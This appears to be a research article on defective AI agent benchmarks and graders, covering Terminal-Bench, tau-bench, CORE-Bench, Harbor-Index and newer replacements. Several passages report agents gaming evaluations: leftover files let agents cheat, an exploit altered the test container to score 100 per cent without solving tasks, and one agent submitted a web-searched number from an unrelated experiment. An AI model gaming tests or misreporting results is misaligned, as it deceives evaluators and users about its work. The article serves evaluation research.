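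The repaired benchmark is probably still flawed. Wang and colleagues' auditor reported major faults in seven tasks that are not among the 28, and their reviewers fully confirmed at least one fault in six of them. One task asks the agent to fit curves to laboratory measurements without specifying the type of curve or the units. In another, the test requires a speed that depends on differences of microseconds. If the reviewers are right, the tests for about 7 per cent of the tasks in version 2.1 can still reject correct work, so an agent's last few failures there are weak evidence of how reliable it is.

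### Editing tests, editing instructions and removing tasks

When an instruction and a test disagree, maintainers can change either one. Z.ai's version adds the test's requirement to the instruction. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the grader expects gives away part of the answer. But a looser test can accept wrong solutions, as Aggarwal and Hu found on SWE-bench Verified. In the task about speeding up a database query, the test reasonably fails any agent that alters the database, so the maintainers kept this rule and added it to the instruction.

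For tasks that lacked resources, the maintainers raised the limit to at least one and a half times what the reference solution and the tests needed, which makes each task feasible without tuning it to a particular agent. They did not change other time limits, although time limits determine many results on Terminal-Bench.

Removing flawed tasks is simpler than repairing them. SWE-bench Verified began this way, and Buchanan and colleagues describe WebArena Verified, from the software company ServiceNow, as a validated subset of WebArena. But a smaller benchmark provides less evidence. Without its 28 defective tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 would have 61 tasks, and a perfect score would put the failure rate below 4.8 per cent instead of 3.3 per cent.

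Removing flawed tasks can also raise scores for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues recalculated scores without the tasks their auditor had flagged, and the average rose on all five benchmarks they tested. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 82.2 per cent with all tasks included, 87.7 per cent without those that had major faults, and 90.8 per cent without any flagged task. Removing every flagged task raised the average agent's score by 9.6 points, while the repairs in version 2.1 raised the average by only about 4.2 points.

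The two figures cover different agents and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. But removing a flawed task has the same effect on the score as assuming the agent would do as well on a repaired version as on the rest of the benchmark. Many flawed tasks are also hard, and agents still fail them after repair. The average pass rate on the 28 repaired tasks is only 48 per cent.

### The bias of reviewing only failures

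Terminal-Bench 2.0 also shows why an audit of failures alone can only raise scores. One of the 28 defective tasks asks the agent to recover lost work in Git, a system that records changes to files. Agents passed it in 98 per cent of attempts on version 2.0, so an audit of failures would have covered few of them. But the benchmark's creators had left files in the container that allowed agents to cheat. Wang and colleagues' auditor missed this defect too, even with access to logs.

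The Terminal-Bench results give a rough idea of the size of the bias. If the maintainers had made only the repairs that raised pass rates, the average score would have risen by 4.9 points instead of 4.2. This 0.7-point difference is small for an agent at 60 per cent, but it would hide a large part of the remaining failures for an agent that appears to succeed 99 per cent of the time.

Reviewing a random sample of passes along with the failures reduces the bias that comes from checking failures alone, and reviewers who don't know the verdict have less reason to favour either result. Rerunning agents after the repair also helps, because a repair can lower a score. Tu and colleagues report that some models' scores rose and others fell after researchers corrected ScienceAgentBench.

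### Maintaining benchmarks like software

Most audits happen once, but 12 of the 28 defective tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had drifted after release. Buchanan and colleagues call the defects that accumulate in an unrepaired benchmark "maintenance debt". This debt grows even when the tasks stay the same, because new agents find valid solutions that the test writers did not foresee.

Buchanan and colleagues propose maintaining a benchmark like software, with numbered releases, a digital fingerprint for each task and a public record of every change. They compare this with other ways to keep a benchmark usable. Freezing the environment makes results repeatable but the tasks less like real work. Regularly adding new tasks, as the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench does, limits contamination but does not repair old tasks. The Terminal-Bench team has since made the workflow part of its review of new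 tasks.

Repeated audits are affordable, as Wang and colleagues estimate that auditing a 500-task benchmark from its files costs 200 to 400 dollars. Maintainers can also rerun every reference solution on a schedule, which would catch most drift before it affects a published score. People still have to judge the reports. Tu and colleagues sorted 272 BixBench reports that matched no known fault in less than an hour, but they were already familiar with the tasks.

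Releasing repaired tasks as a new version of a benchmark makes progress harder to track. An agent that scored 75 per cent on version 2.0 may be as good as a newer one that scored 80 per cent on version 2.1, since the repairs alone changed some scores by up to 12 points. A fair comparison requires running the older agent on the new version, which costs money and becomes impossible once its developer withdraws the model.

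## What failures remain after flawed tasks are removed

After repairing or removing a benchmark's flawed tasks, researchers can rerun the agents and see which failures remain. If the agents now score 100 per cent, most of the earlier failures probably came from the benchmark. Failures that remain on sound tasks are real failures by the agents. Researchers have tried this with short questions, customer-service tasks and the reproduction of published research.

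### Real errors on simple questions

Vendrow and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, in February 2025. They introduced the term "platinum benchmark" for a test that people have checked carefully enough to make a perfect score possible. They started with fifteen older tests covering school maths, logic puzzles, tables, reading comprehension, common sense and questions about images. They gave questions from each test to several leading models, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and deleted badly written questions, which usually had no simple fix. One deleted GSM8K question begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. The checks left 3,000 of the original 3,662 questions.

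The paper's introduction puts the share of faulty GSM8K questions at 5 per cent, but its detailed count is 27 of 300 sampled questions, or 9 per cent. Leading models were already scoring about 95 per cent on GSM8K, so they must have given the recorded answer to some of the faulty questions.

The table shows the average number of errors per model on four of the sets, across 24 models and model settings.

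| Question set | Errors before cleaning | Errors after cleaning | Share of errors due to faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | 18.8 of 300 | 4.3 of 273 | 77% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 10.1 of 300 | 5.2 of 274 | 48% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.2 of 250 | 9.9 of 164 | 82% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 of 200 | 15.0 of 195 | 10% |

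Faulty questions caused more than half of the errors on eight of the fourteen text-only sets, so the common view that the leftover errors are label noise was mostly right on those sets. On the Winograd set, faulty questions caused almost none of the errors.

The strongest model, OpenAI's o1 at its high reasoning setting, made no errors on ten of the fourteen text sets and got 13 of the 2,752 text questions wrong overall, about 0.5 per cent. The paper's introduction suggests a worse record, since it states that no leading model achieved a perfect score on most of the tasks. No model answered all 274 of the cleaned GSM8K questions correctly, and the two best each got one wrong.

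Some of the remaining errors are plainly the models' own. In one Winograd question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets doing so because "it" got full of ink. Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen.

Vendrow and colleagues also found errors that they could reproduce on new questions. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that had no remainder. Asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classes of 66 students, it correctly calculated 737 and then answered 738. It made the same mistake on 20 per cent of newly generated problems of this kind whose answer was a prime number. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85 per cent of the time. A reproducible error is stronger evidence of a real model failure than a single wrong answer, because it doesn't depend on the original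 benchmark's answer key.

A separate group's work gives some reason to trust the cleaned answer keys. Fourteen experts had independently relabelled part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and 100 of the maths questions they relabelled were also in the cleaned sets. The two groups agreed on 99 of them, and Vendrow and colleagues attribute the one disagreement to a mistake by one of the experts.

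The cleaning method could still have biased the results. If every model matched a wrong answer key, the question stayed in the set, so a better model could answer it correctly and lose a point. The cleaning also removed 86 of the 250 SQuAD questions, and users of a real system ask ambiguous questions too. The cleaned sets measure how often a model fails on clear questions, which is probably less often than it fails in use.

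The larger limitation is that the experiment tested models available in January 2025, which answered questions without using tools. Models that had scored better on other tests also made fewer errors here. Mistral Small's average error rate across the text categories was 11.1 per cent, and o1's was 0.75 per cent. Today's much stronger models may have eliminated many of the errors. The experiment shows that models in early 2025 still made some real errors after label noise was removed, but it can't show how many remain now or whether agents have a similar remainder on longer tasks.

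### Confidence and consistency on verified tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task, and compared the results on all 50 tasks with those on the 26 verified ones. They measured accuracy and four aspects of reliability.

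- Consistency includes whether repeated runs of a task end in the same verdict. If the agent passes a share p of its runs on a task, the task scores (2p − 1)², so five passes or five failures score 1, four passes out of five score 0.36 and three out of five score 0.04.
- Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tool calls fail at random.
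- Predictability compares the agent's results with the confidence, from 0 to 100, that it reports after each task.
- Safety measures how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check, and how much harm this could cause. An AI judge looks for such violations in the record of each run.

On the verified tasks, accuracy rose significantly, and predictability and safety improved for almost every model. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably.

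Predictability improved most, as Rabanser and colleagues expected, because a wrong answer key makes a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 95 per cent confidence on each of 100 tasks and completes 95 of them. If the key wrongly fails 10 of those 95, the recorded success rate is 85 per cent, and the agent appears overconfident by ten points. For a strong agent, this apparent overconfidence roughly equals the grader's false-failure rate. Training the agent's confidence to match the recorded results would teach it to doubt correct work, and a company that sends low-confidence jobs to a reviewer would then pay for unnecessary checks.

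A faulty key also hides how well the agent can tell which of its tasks went wrong. Suppose the agent gives every task it completed a higher confidence than every task it failed. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success then always has the higher confidence. With the faulty key, however, 10 of the 15 recorded failures are correct work with high confidence, and a recorded success has higher confidence than one of these only half the time. The recorded success would therefore have the higher confidence in only about two thirds of pairs, even though the agent's confidence perfectly separated the tasks it completed from those it failed.

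Deleting tasks that an overconfident agent failed will improve its calibration even if the tasks were sound, so the better calibration doesn't prove that the deleted tasks were flawed. The evidence that the 24 tasks were flawed comes from the earlier review of the tasks.

The same kind of arithmetic suggests why consistency barely changed. An agent fails all five attempts at a task whose key rejects all correct work, so the task gets the top score for consistency. If ten of 50 tasks were like that and the other 40 averaged 0.70, the whole set would average 0.76, and removing the faulty tasks would lower the average to 0.70. Robustness is a ratio, so faulty tasks largely cancel out. If a fifth of the tasks reject everything, accuracy falls by a fifth under both normal and altered conditions, and the ratio stays the same.

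Agents were still inconsistent on the 26 verified tasks, so mistakes in the answer key can't be the main cause. Other test conditions could contribute, such as tau-bench's use of a language model to play the customer. Rabanser and colleagues removed most of the randomness in word choice by setting the models' temperature to zero, except for reasoning models, which don't offer that setting. This may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use.

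Their wider results suggest that reliability improves more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The agents handled failed tool calls well but often did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers compared a cleaned version with the original only for tau-bench, so errors in GAIA's answer key could account for part of the flat trend there.

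Twenty-six tasks are too few to measure a low failure rate. An agent that passed all of them could still fail 11 per cent of similar tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark, and they caution that another could give very different results. They acknowledge in the published paper that they miscalculated outcome consistency in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from the preprint may be wrong.

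### A cleaned benchmark on which agents score 100 per cent

The most direct evidence about saturated agent benchmarks comes from CORE-Bench. In its hardest version, an agent receives the code and data of a published paper, installs the software it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the results. The researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted an agent that scored close to 100 per cent once he had corrected a few grading errors by hand, and the benchmark appeared to be solved.

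Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, cleaned it instead of retiring it. An AI tool searched the records of strong agents' runs for suspicious passes and failures, and people then read every failed run and every run the tool had flagged. They found 15 tasks with errors:

- In seven tasks, the grader rejected acceptable answers, for example because an agent reported an exact value and the key held the rounded one from a figure.
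- Four tasks were unsolvable, because their data had disappeared from the internet or their results changed from run to run.
- Three tasks had an unclear or mistaken question.
- One task had the wrong answer in the key. The question asked for the highest value on a chart's axis, and the key gave the lowest.

They also found 20 tasks, four of them among the 15, in which an agent could get the answer without reproducing anything. Some papers' files already contained the results. In another task, the agent had to name the blue line in a plot and could guess it from the plotting software's usual colour order. In total, 31 of the 45 tasks needed attention.

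Most of these faults had stayed hidden while agents were weaker. Early agents usually failed because they couldn't install compatible versions of the software, so they rarely reached the point where a wrong answer key or a shortcut would matter.

Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten to make the 39-task CORE-Bench v1.1. They then tested 20 combinations of model, harness and settings. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, with a 95 per cent interval from 91 to 100 per cent. The researchers write that four agents tied at 97.4 per cent, or one failure each, but their results list five. All five used OpenAI's Codex harness and had an interval from 87 to 99.5 per cent.

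The best agents still scored near the top after the shortcuts were closed, which suggests that their earlier high scores did not depend mainly on shortcuts.

One task is worth 2.6 points on this benchmark, so small differences in score mean little. When the researchers changed only the number of helper agents that GPT-5.4 could run at once, it scored 94.9 per cent with a limit of one, 97.4 with three, 92.3 with six and 97.4 with nine. These scores differ by at most two tasks and show no trend.

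To test whether high scores carry over to other fields, Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks, CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"). Ten tasks come from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science, whereas the main set covers computer science, social science and medicine. Twelve Codex agents scored between 84.2 and 100 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 94.9 per cent on the main set and 100 per cent on the new one, while GPT-5.4 at its high reasoning setting fell from 97.4 to 89.5 per cent. With only 19 tasks, even a perfect score has an uncertainty interval from 83 to 100 per cent, so neither change is good evidence of how well a model transfers to new fields.

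The way the researchers built the second set probably favours the agents. After the twelve agents had attempted a set of 24 tasks, the researchers read the failed attempts, removed five tasks and regraded one. They then reported the same agents' scores on the remaining 19. Some removals may have been justified. In one CORE-Bench task, three runs of the original code had produced the same answer when the benchmark was built, but several agents later failed the task without any visible mistake, and two further runs of the code produced a different answer. However, if one of the five removed tasks was sound and an agent that now scores 100 per cent had failed it, keeping that task would have lowered the agent's score to 95 per cent.

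### The causes of 56 failures

Nadgir and colleagues also classified the failures that remained on the cleaned main set. They compared Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in three of four harnesses. Of the 390 attempts in the ten runs, 56 failed. An AI model sorted the failures by cause.

| Cause | Claude Code | Codex | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
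| Timeout after repeated failed fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Could not install the required software | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout during a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |
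| Attempts | 78 | 78 | 117 | 117 | 390 |

Only the last three causes, which account for six failures, look like possible artifacts of the test. In one timeout, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed a software bug and computed the correct number but ran out of time before submitting the answer. The other 50 failures, about 90 per cent, came from something the agent did or couldn't do. If this classification is right, the cleaning removed most of the false failures.

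Many of the 50 failures depended on the harness. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9 per cent in Codex and 51.3 per cent in CORE-Agent. It failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but passed each of them in at least one other harness. In one of these failures, the links to the data folder were broken. Instead of repairing the links, GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. In Codex, it ran the code, traced a crash to a single setting, changed it and got the right answer.

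This doesn't mean that CORE-Agent is a poor harness, because Claude Opus 4.6 achieved the benchmark's only perfect score there. The same model scored 92.3 per cent in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, and 82.1 per cent in the open-source OpenCode. Part of the difference may come from the time limit, which was five hours per task in CORE-Agent and 45 minutes in the other harnesses, though CORE-Agent had fewer retries.

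Agents with equal scores can also fail on different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 per cent in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, failing seven of the 39 tasks in each. Its results differed between the two harnesses on 12 tasks, so only one task was failed in both. For Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task had at least one harness in which the model passed it. This is good evidence that no task in v1.1 is impossible, but much weaker evidence of reliability, since nobody can pick the right harness for each task in advance.

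The run records suggest one reason why harnesses matter so much. Agents that found and fixed the cause of a problem in the paper's code passed 95.2 per cent of the time, while those that abandoned the code and wrote their own version passed 67.8 per cent of the time. Codex agents repaired the code directly in 82 per cent of cases, and CORE-Agent agents did so in 49 per cent. Task difficulty does not seem to explain the gap in success rates, because on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred, the rates were 96 and 68 per cent, almost the same as overall.

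### Whether agents know when they have failed

Nadgir and colleagues ran five Codex agents another five times on each task and asked for a confidence rating after every attempt. The agents passed 93 per cent of the attempts, but their confidence averaged 32 per cent. Faulty grading can't easily explain this gap. Failing correct work makes an agent look overconfident, and these agents were far too unsure of their work. The grader would have had to pass wrong work in most of the attempts to produce a gap this large.

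The agents' ratings of their own confidence were no better than guesswork at separating successes from failures. Agents were less confident when they had met more errors while running commands, but those errors had no relation to the final result, since an agent can fix several errors and still do the job. At a 7 per cent failure rate, a company that gives an agent 1,000 jobs a week would have about 70 failures, and the agent's ratings wouldn't help a reviewer find them. This result is only rough, because each agent made about 200 attempts, so each comparison includes only around 14 failures.

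In the same runs, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, which seems to conflict with the finding that cleaning tau-bench did not improve consistency. This is partly explained by arithmetic, because an agent that passes 93 per cent of its attempts can't score below about 0.74 on outcome consistency, however its failures are spread over the tasks, and one that passes everything must score 1. Rabanser and colleagues accept that reliability becomes redundant at perfect accuracy but think agents are still far from it on realistic tasks. On a saturated benchmark with 39 tasks, consistency adds little to the accuracy score.

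### Artifacts or a lasting tail

The case that the remaining errors are mostly artifacts is strongest for benchmarks that nobody has cleaned. Faulty questions caused most errors on most of the older question sets, and more than two thirds of the original CORE-Bench tasks needed changes. After the cleaning, one agent had no failures and five had one each.

The opposing argument is that removing flawed tasks exposes a small set of real failures that were already there. Models failed on simple questions with verified answers, and some of their mistakes recurred on newly written questions. Agents gave inconsistent results on the verified airline tasks. Most of the classified CORE-Bench failures had ordinary causes, such as a wrong calculation or an abandoned attempt.

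The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because they need different amounts of evidence. One failure on a sound task, confirmed by a careful reader, is enough to show that an agent has a real tail of failures. To show that it has none, or only a very small one, an evaluator needs a perfect record on far more sound tasks than the 39 in CORE-Bench v1.1. A perfect score on a cleaned benchmark of this size therefore can't rule out a tail, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the earlier failures were all noise.

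The evidence for a *lasting* tail of failures is weaker. The errors found on the question sets come from models that are now well over a year old. The tau-bench comparison includes models up to mid-2026, but it covers 26 tasks, and the researchers describe its effect on consistency and robustness only in general terms. On CORE-Bench, stronger models generally failed less often within the same harness. In Codex, for example, GPT-5 scored 84.6 per cent and GPT-5.3-Codex 97.4. That pattern fits both a tail that keeps shrinking and one that levels off at 1 or 2 per cent. Telling them apart would require testing several generations of models on the same, much larger set of clean tasks.

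The number of remaining failures depends on the harness, which weakens both positions more than the debate usually allows. On the same clean tasks, GPT-5.4 had 19 failures in CORE-Agent but only one or two in Codex, so a critic could cite the first result as proof of a large tail and a defender could cite the second as proof of almost none. Even a software update can make a large difference. With GPT-5.1, version 0.122 of Codex scored about 40 per cent higher than version 0.130, in which the agent stopped much earlier and wrote about a quarter as much text. A company that deploys an agent gets the model and the harness together, so it should treat these failures as real. But they don't show a lasting weakness of the model, because a better harness might remove them.

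Work outside the benchmark suggests that even tasks without errors miss some kinds of failure. Five researchers on Nadgir and colleagues' team reproduced results from 20 published papers with help from Codex, running GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. This agent had scored 97.4 per cent on the benchmark's main set and 100 per cent on the second. In 19 of 25 sessions, it did all the work after a person had started it. In the other six, someone had to step in. In one session, the agent ran the code on the wrong sample of the data until a researcher told it to consult the paper. In another, it used the settings stored with the code instead of the ones needed to reproduce the paper's result.

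Six interventions in 25 sessions don't mean the agent failed 24 per cent of the time. The instructions told it to ask for help when stuck, and at least one of its questions was sensible, since it had worked out that training all the models from scratch would take more than ten days. The researchers had also not confirmed that every paper could be reproduced. But users' requests often leave open which data or settings to use, and people who clean a benchmark remove that ambiguity.

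## Harder replacement benchmarks and their own defects

A common way to build a harder replacement for a saturated benchmark is to test current agents on candidate tasks and keep the tasks they fail. But agents also fail broken tasks, so this method keeps those along with the difficult ones.

### What a difficulty filter does to flawed tasks

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate tasks, of which 950 are sound and 50 are broken because they reject all correct work. If current agents solve 80 per cent of the sound tasks, they fail the other 190 and all 50 broken ones. The team keeps only the 240 tasks that agents fail, and 21 per cent of those are broken.

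| Sound tasks that agents solve | Sound tasks kept | Broken tasks kept | Broken share of the new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | 10 | 50 | 84% |

In general, if a share q of the candidates is broken and agents solve a share s of the sound ones, the broken share after filtering is

q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − s)]

The original 1,000 tasks had a score ceiling of 95 per cent. In the filtered set, the ceiling falls to 79 per cent if agents solved 80 per cent of the sound tasks, and to 49 per cent if they solved 95 per cent.

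Most flawed tasks accept some solutions, so filtering raises the broken share less than it would if they rejected everything. On SWE-bench Verified, leading agents solved 31 per cent of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges had flagged as unfair. If agents also passed 31 per cent of the broken candidates here, the two broken shares would fall from 21 to 15 per cent and from 51 to 42 per cent. An audit after filtering that found and removed two thirds of the 50 broken tasks would lower the original shares more, to 8 and 26 per cent.

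The filter also removes most tasks that current agents pass because of a weak test or a leaked answer, so the remaining tasks are more likely to have tests that are too strict. It can't remove weak tests that only a stronger agent would exploit.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide data to compare with this calculation in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They converted 54 benchmarks with 6,627 tasks to one format and kept the 1,311 tasks that three leading models, each in two harnesses, solved in at most six of 18 attempts. An AI auditor cut these to 307 by checking whether the instruction matched the tests and whether the difficulty came from the work itself. Fourteen people then reviewed the remaining tasks, and the team rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. If that share held for all 1,311, about 440 of the original 6,627 tasks were broken, or 6.6 per cent,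 which is close to the 5 per cent in the example. This is a rough check, because the reviewers saw only tasks that the AI auditor had let through.

Some of the defects came from the conversion. On four tasks from GAIA2, a benchmark in which the environment changes while the agent works, the converted version never triggered the events the grader needed, so every attempt timed out. Others predated the conversion. One task from CRustBench, in which agents translate C programs into Rust, rejected correct translations that did not use one particular hand-written interface.

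In the last stage, senior reviewers read run logs for 100 tasks and repaired what they could. They dropped the tasks that stayed broken, along with those that became too easy once repaired because much of their difficulty had come from the defect. The finished Harbor-Index has 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks.

### Writing and checking new tasks

DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam consist mainly of newly written tasks, so they don't inherit the flaws of older sets. Their creators still look for tasks that current agents fail. Terminal-Bench's creators, for example, requested contributions to version 3.0 that were "well beyond the current frontier of model ability". A contributor who tests a draft on an agent and submits it only if the agent fails is applying the difficulty filter, perhaps without noticing.

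The people who write benchmark tasks have very different backgrounds. Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 coding tasks for 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, the writers created these tasks from scratch and never submitted their solutions to the projects, which limits contamination. Terminal-Bench credits more than 100 contributors and reviewers for version 3.0, which supplied all the tasks in 4.0. Scale Labs says it contributed more of the launch tasks than any other organisation. The benchmark's sponsors include Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents took the top places at launch.

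More than 250 industry experts helped develop *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which covers over 1,000 tasks in 55 professional fields. By contrast, about 90 per cent of the 108 desktop tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and the software itself. Interviews with practitioners produced good tasks but cost too much to use widely. Tasks proposed by a language model often had unrealistic files and did not allow for other valid solutions.

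Terminal-Bench's reviewers run the reference solution, a leading agent and an agent that tries to cheat, and experts compare each instruction with its tests. For OSWorld 2.0, two people independently complete every task, and then several leading agents attempt it. Human attempts are probably better than a run of the reference solution at catching tests that are too strict, because a person may find a valid solution that the task's writer didn't consider. The OSWorld team also looks for ways to earn credit without doing the work. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the stops along the way, a driving route would pass.

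### Grading and publication

DeepSWE uses a hand-written program to check what the code does instead of how the agent wrote it. Terminal-Bench's harness copies the files the agent leaves behind to a separate container, where tests examine them. This separation prevents a serious kind of exploit. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites one that scored 100 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task, because the tests ran in a container that the agent's work could alter.

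Most tasks in Agents' Last Exam have scripts that compare the agent's files with hidden expert answers. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) report in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* that under 7 per cent of tasks rely on AI judges. OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and AI judges decide about 12 per cent of the total score. It uses self-hosted copies of 31 web services, so changes to live websites cannot break its tasks as they did in the original OSWorld.

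None of these benchmarks is fully private. OSWorld 2.0 and Harbor-Index released their tasks and recordings of agents' runs, and outside researchers have audited public tasks from the others. Publishing tasks makes such audits possible, but it can also make it easier for agents to find the answers. Terminal-Bench gives agents internet access and only tells them not to look for solutions, which its team calls "surprisingly effective". Version 4.0 nevertheless dropped two tasks because their solutions had become public.

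That release removed eight tasks in all and repaired 19, leaving 66. Snorkel AI (2026), one of the benchmark's supporters, confirms that the release added no new tasks. It also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

### The successors to tau-bench

τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, keeps the shop and airline conversations and adds telecom support and banking. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes the 97 banking tasks. The agent has to look up the bank's policy, which isn't in its instructions. For all but one task, a program compares the final database with the correct one. The main measure is pass^k, so this is one of the few hard benchmarks that focus on reliability. But leading models pass only about 25 per cent of single attempts, and even when given the relevant documents, the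 best reach about 40 per cent.

The creators have also repaired old tasks, and *MAD-OPD* (2026) reports more than 75 fixes to the shop and airline sets. The way they released some changes makes scores hard to compare. In March 2026 they added an AI judge to the grading of 112 shop tasks, although only 40 contain anything for it to judge. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) notes that the same release changed the correct actions or the customer's script in some tasks but kept the old task identifiers. Scores reported under the same identifier can therefore come from different versions of a task.

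Terminal-Bench has a clearer rule. When the first part of its version number changes, evaluators must rerun their agents. When the second part changes, they only have to regrade the saved work, and when the third part changes, the old results remain valid.

A newer relative, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), tests whether an agent can build a customer-service agent. Each of its 53 tasks has a reference score, measured from the strongest expert-built configuration for that type of task. A better configuration may exist, so this score isn't a true ceiling, but it is a firmer point of comparison than 100 per cent.

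### Current scores

The table lists high published scores on the replacement benchmarks. Most come from models that their developers have since replaced, so the current best scores are probably higher.

| Benchmark | Tasks | High published score | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 83.8% (on 89 of the tasks) | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 74 | 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex |
| Harbor-Index | 82 | 28.0% | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
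| τ²-bench, banking | 97 | about 25% | leading models |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 20.6% | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | not given | below 1% | average over several agents |

The Terminal-Bench score can't be compared directly with scores on version 4.0, which has different time limits and fewer tasks. Scores on DeepSWE, released in May 2026, already look close to the range where flawed tasks start to determine the result.

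### An audit of the official graders

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, audited the graders of several replacement benchmarks by running them on work of known quality. They wanted trustworthy verdicts for testing their own tool, an AI system that writes graders. The official grader should accept the reference solution and harmless variations on it, and reject an empty attempt and a near miss, such as the reference solution with one step left out. When a grader gave an unexpected verdict, the researchers checked whether the grader or the test work was at fault.

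An AI auditor read the grader code for 82 public tasks in Agents' Last Exam and listed 723 suspected defects. A second AI model tried to refute each one but could not refute 158. The researchers could test 70 of these by making a piece of work for each and running the grader on it. The tests confirmed 36 defects in 27 tasks and ruled out two. One test didn't run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks on the researchers' machines.

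| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Work the researchers submitted to the grader | Tasks with a confirmed defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | Examples aimed at a suspected flaw in the grader's code | 27 |
| DeepSWE | 106 | The reference solution with one block of changes removed | 36 |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | An empty attempt, or the reference actions with one step missing or one value altered | 57 |
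| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 of 66 | The reference solution cut short, or with one output file corrupted | 6 |
| TB-Science (scientific terminal tasks) | 39 of 70 | As for Terminal-Bench | 3 |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | 500 | The same answer twice | 72 |

The rates can't be ranked against each other because the audits used different methods. For Agents' Last Exam, the auditor read each grader and targeted its weak point. For the two terminal benchmarks, the researchers used generic corruptions, such as multiplying a number by 1.1 or cutting off the end of a file, which they acknowledge are a weaker test of a grader. A more targeted audit of Terminal-Bench would probably find more defects.

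Zhang and colleagues list 6 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks and 3 of 70 TB-Science tasks as defective, but they could test only 33 and 39 tasks respectively. The defect rates among tested tasks are therefore 18 and 8 per cent instead of 9 and 4. On 22 of the 33 excluded Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution ran but failed the task's tests. The researchers attributed these failures to their own set-up, not the benchmark, but other evaluators with a similar set-up would record false failures on the same tasks.

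In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of the 82 tasks have a confirmed defect. The number rises to 62 when it includes suspected defects that survived attempts at refutation but that nobody could confirm by running the grader.

Zhang and colleagues' finding that 36 DeepSWE tasks accept an incomplete solution and Datacurve's finding that its graders accept only 0.3 per cent of wrong solutions may both be right. Datacurve measured how often the graders accepted wrong solutions written by agents, while Zhang and colleagues looked for a single incomplete solution that passes. Agents may seldom write a near-perfect solution that lacks only the untested piece. Zhang and colleagues also assume that every block of code they removed mattered, but some may have been dispensable. When they removed single lines, at least 18 of the 50 affected tasks had lost only a comment or documentation. They still rate DeepSWE's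 graders as the strongest they examined.

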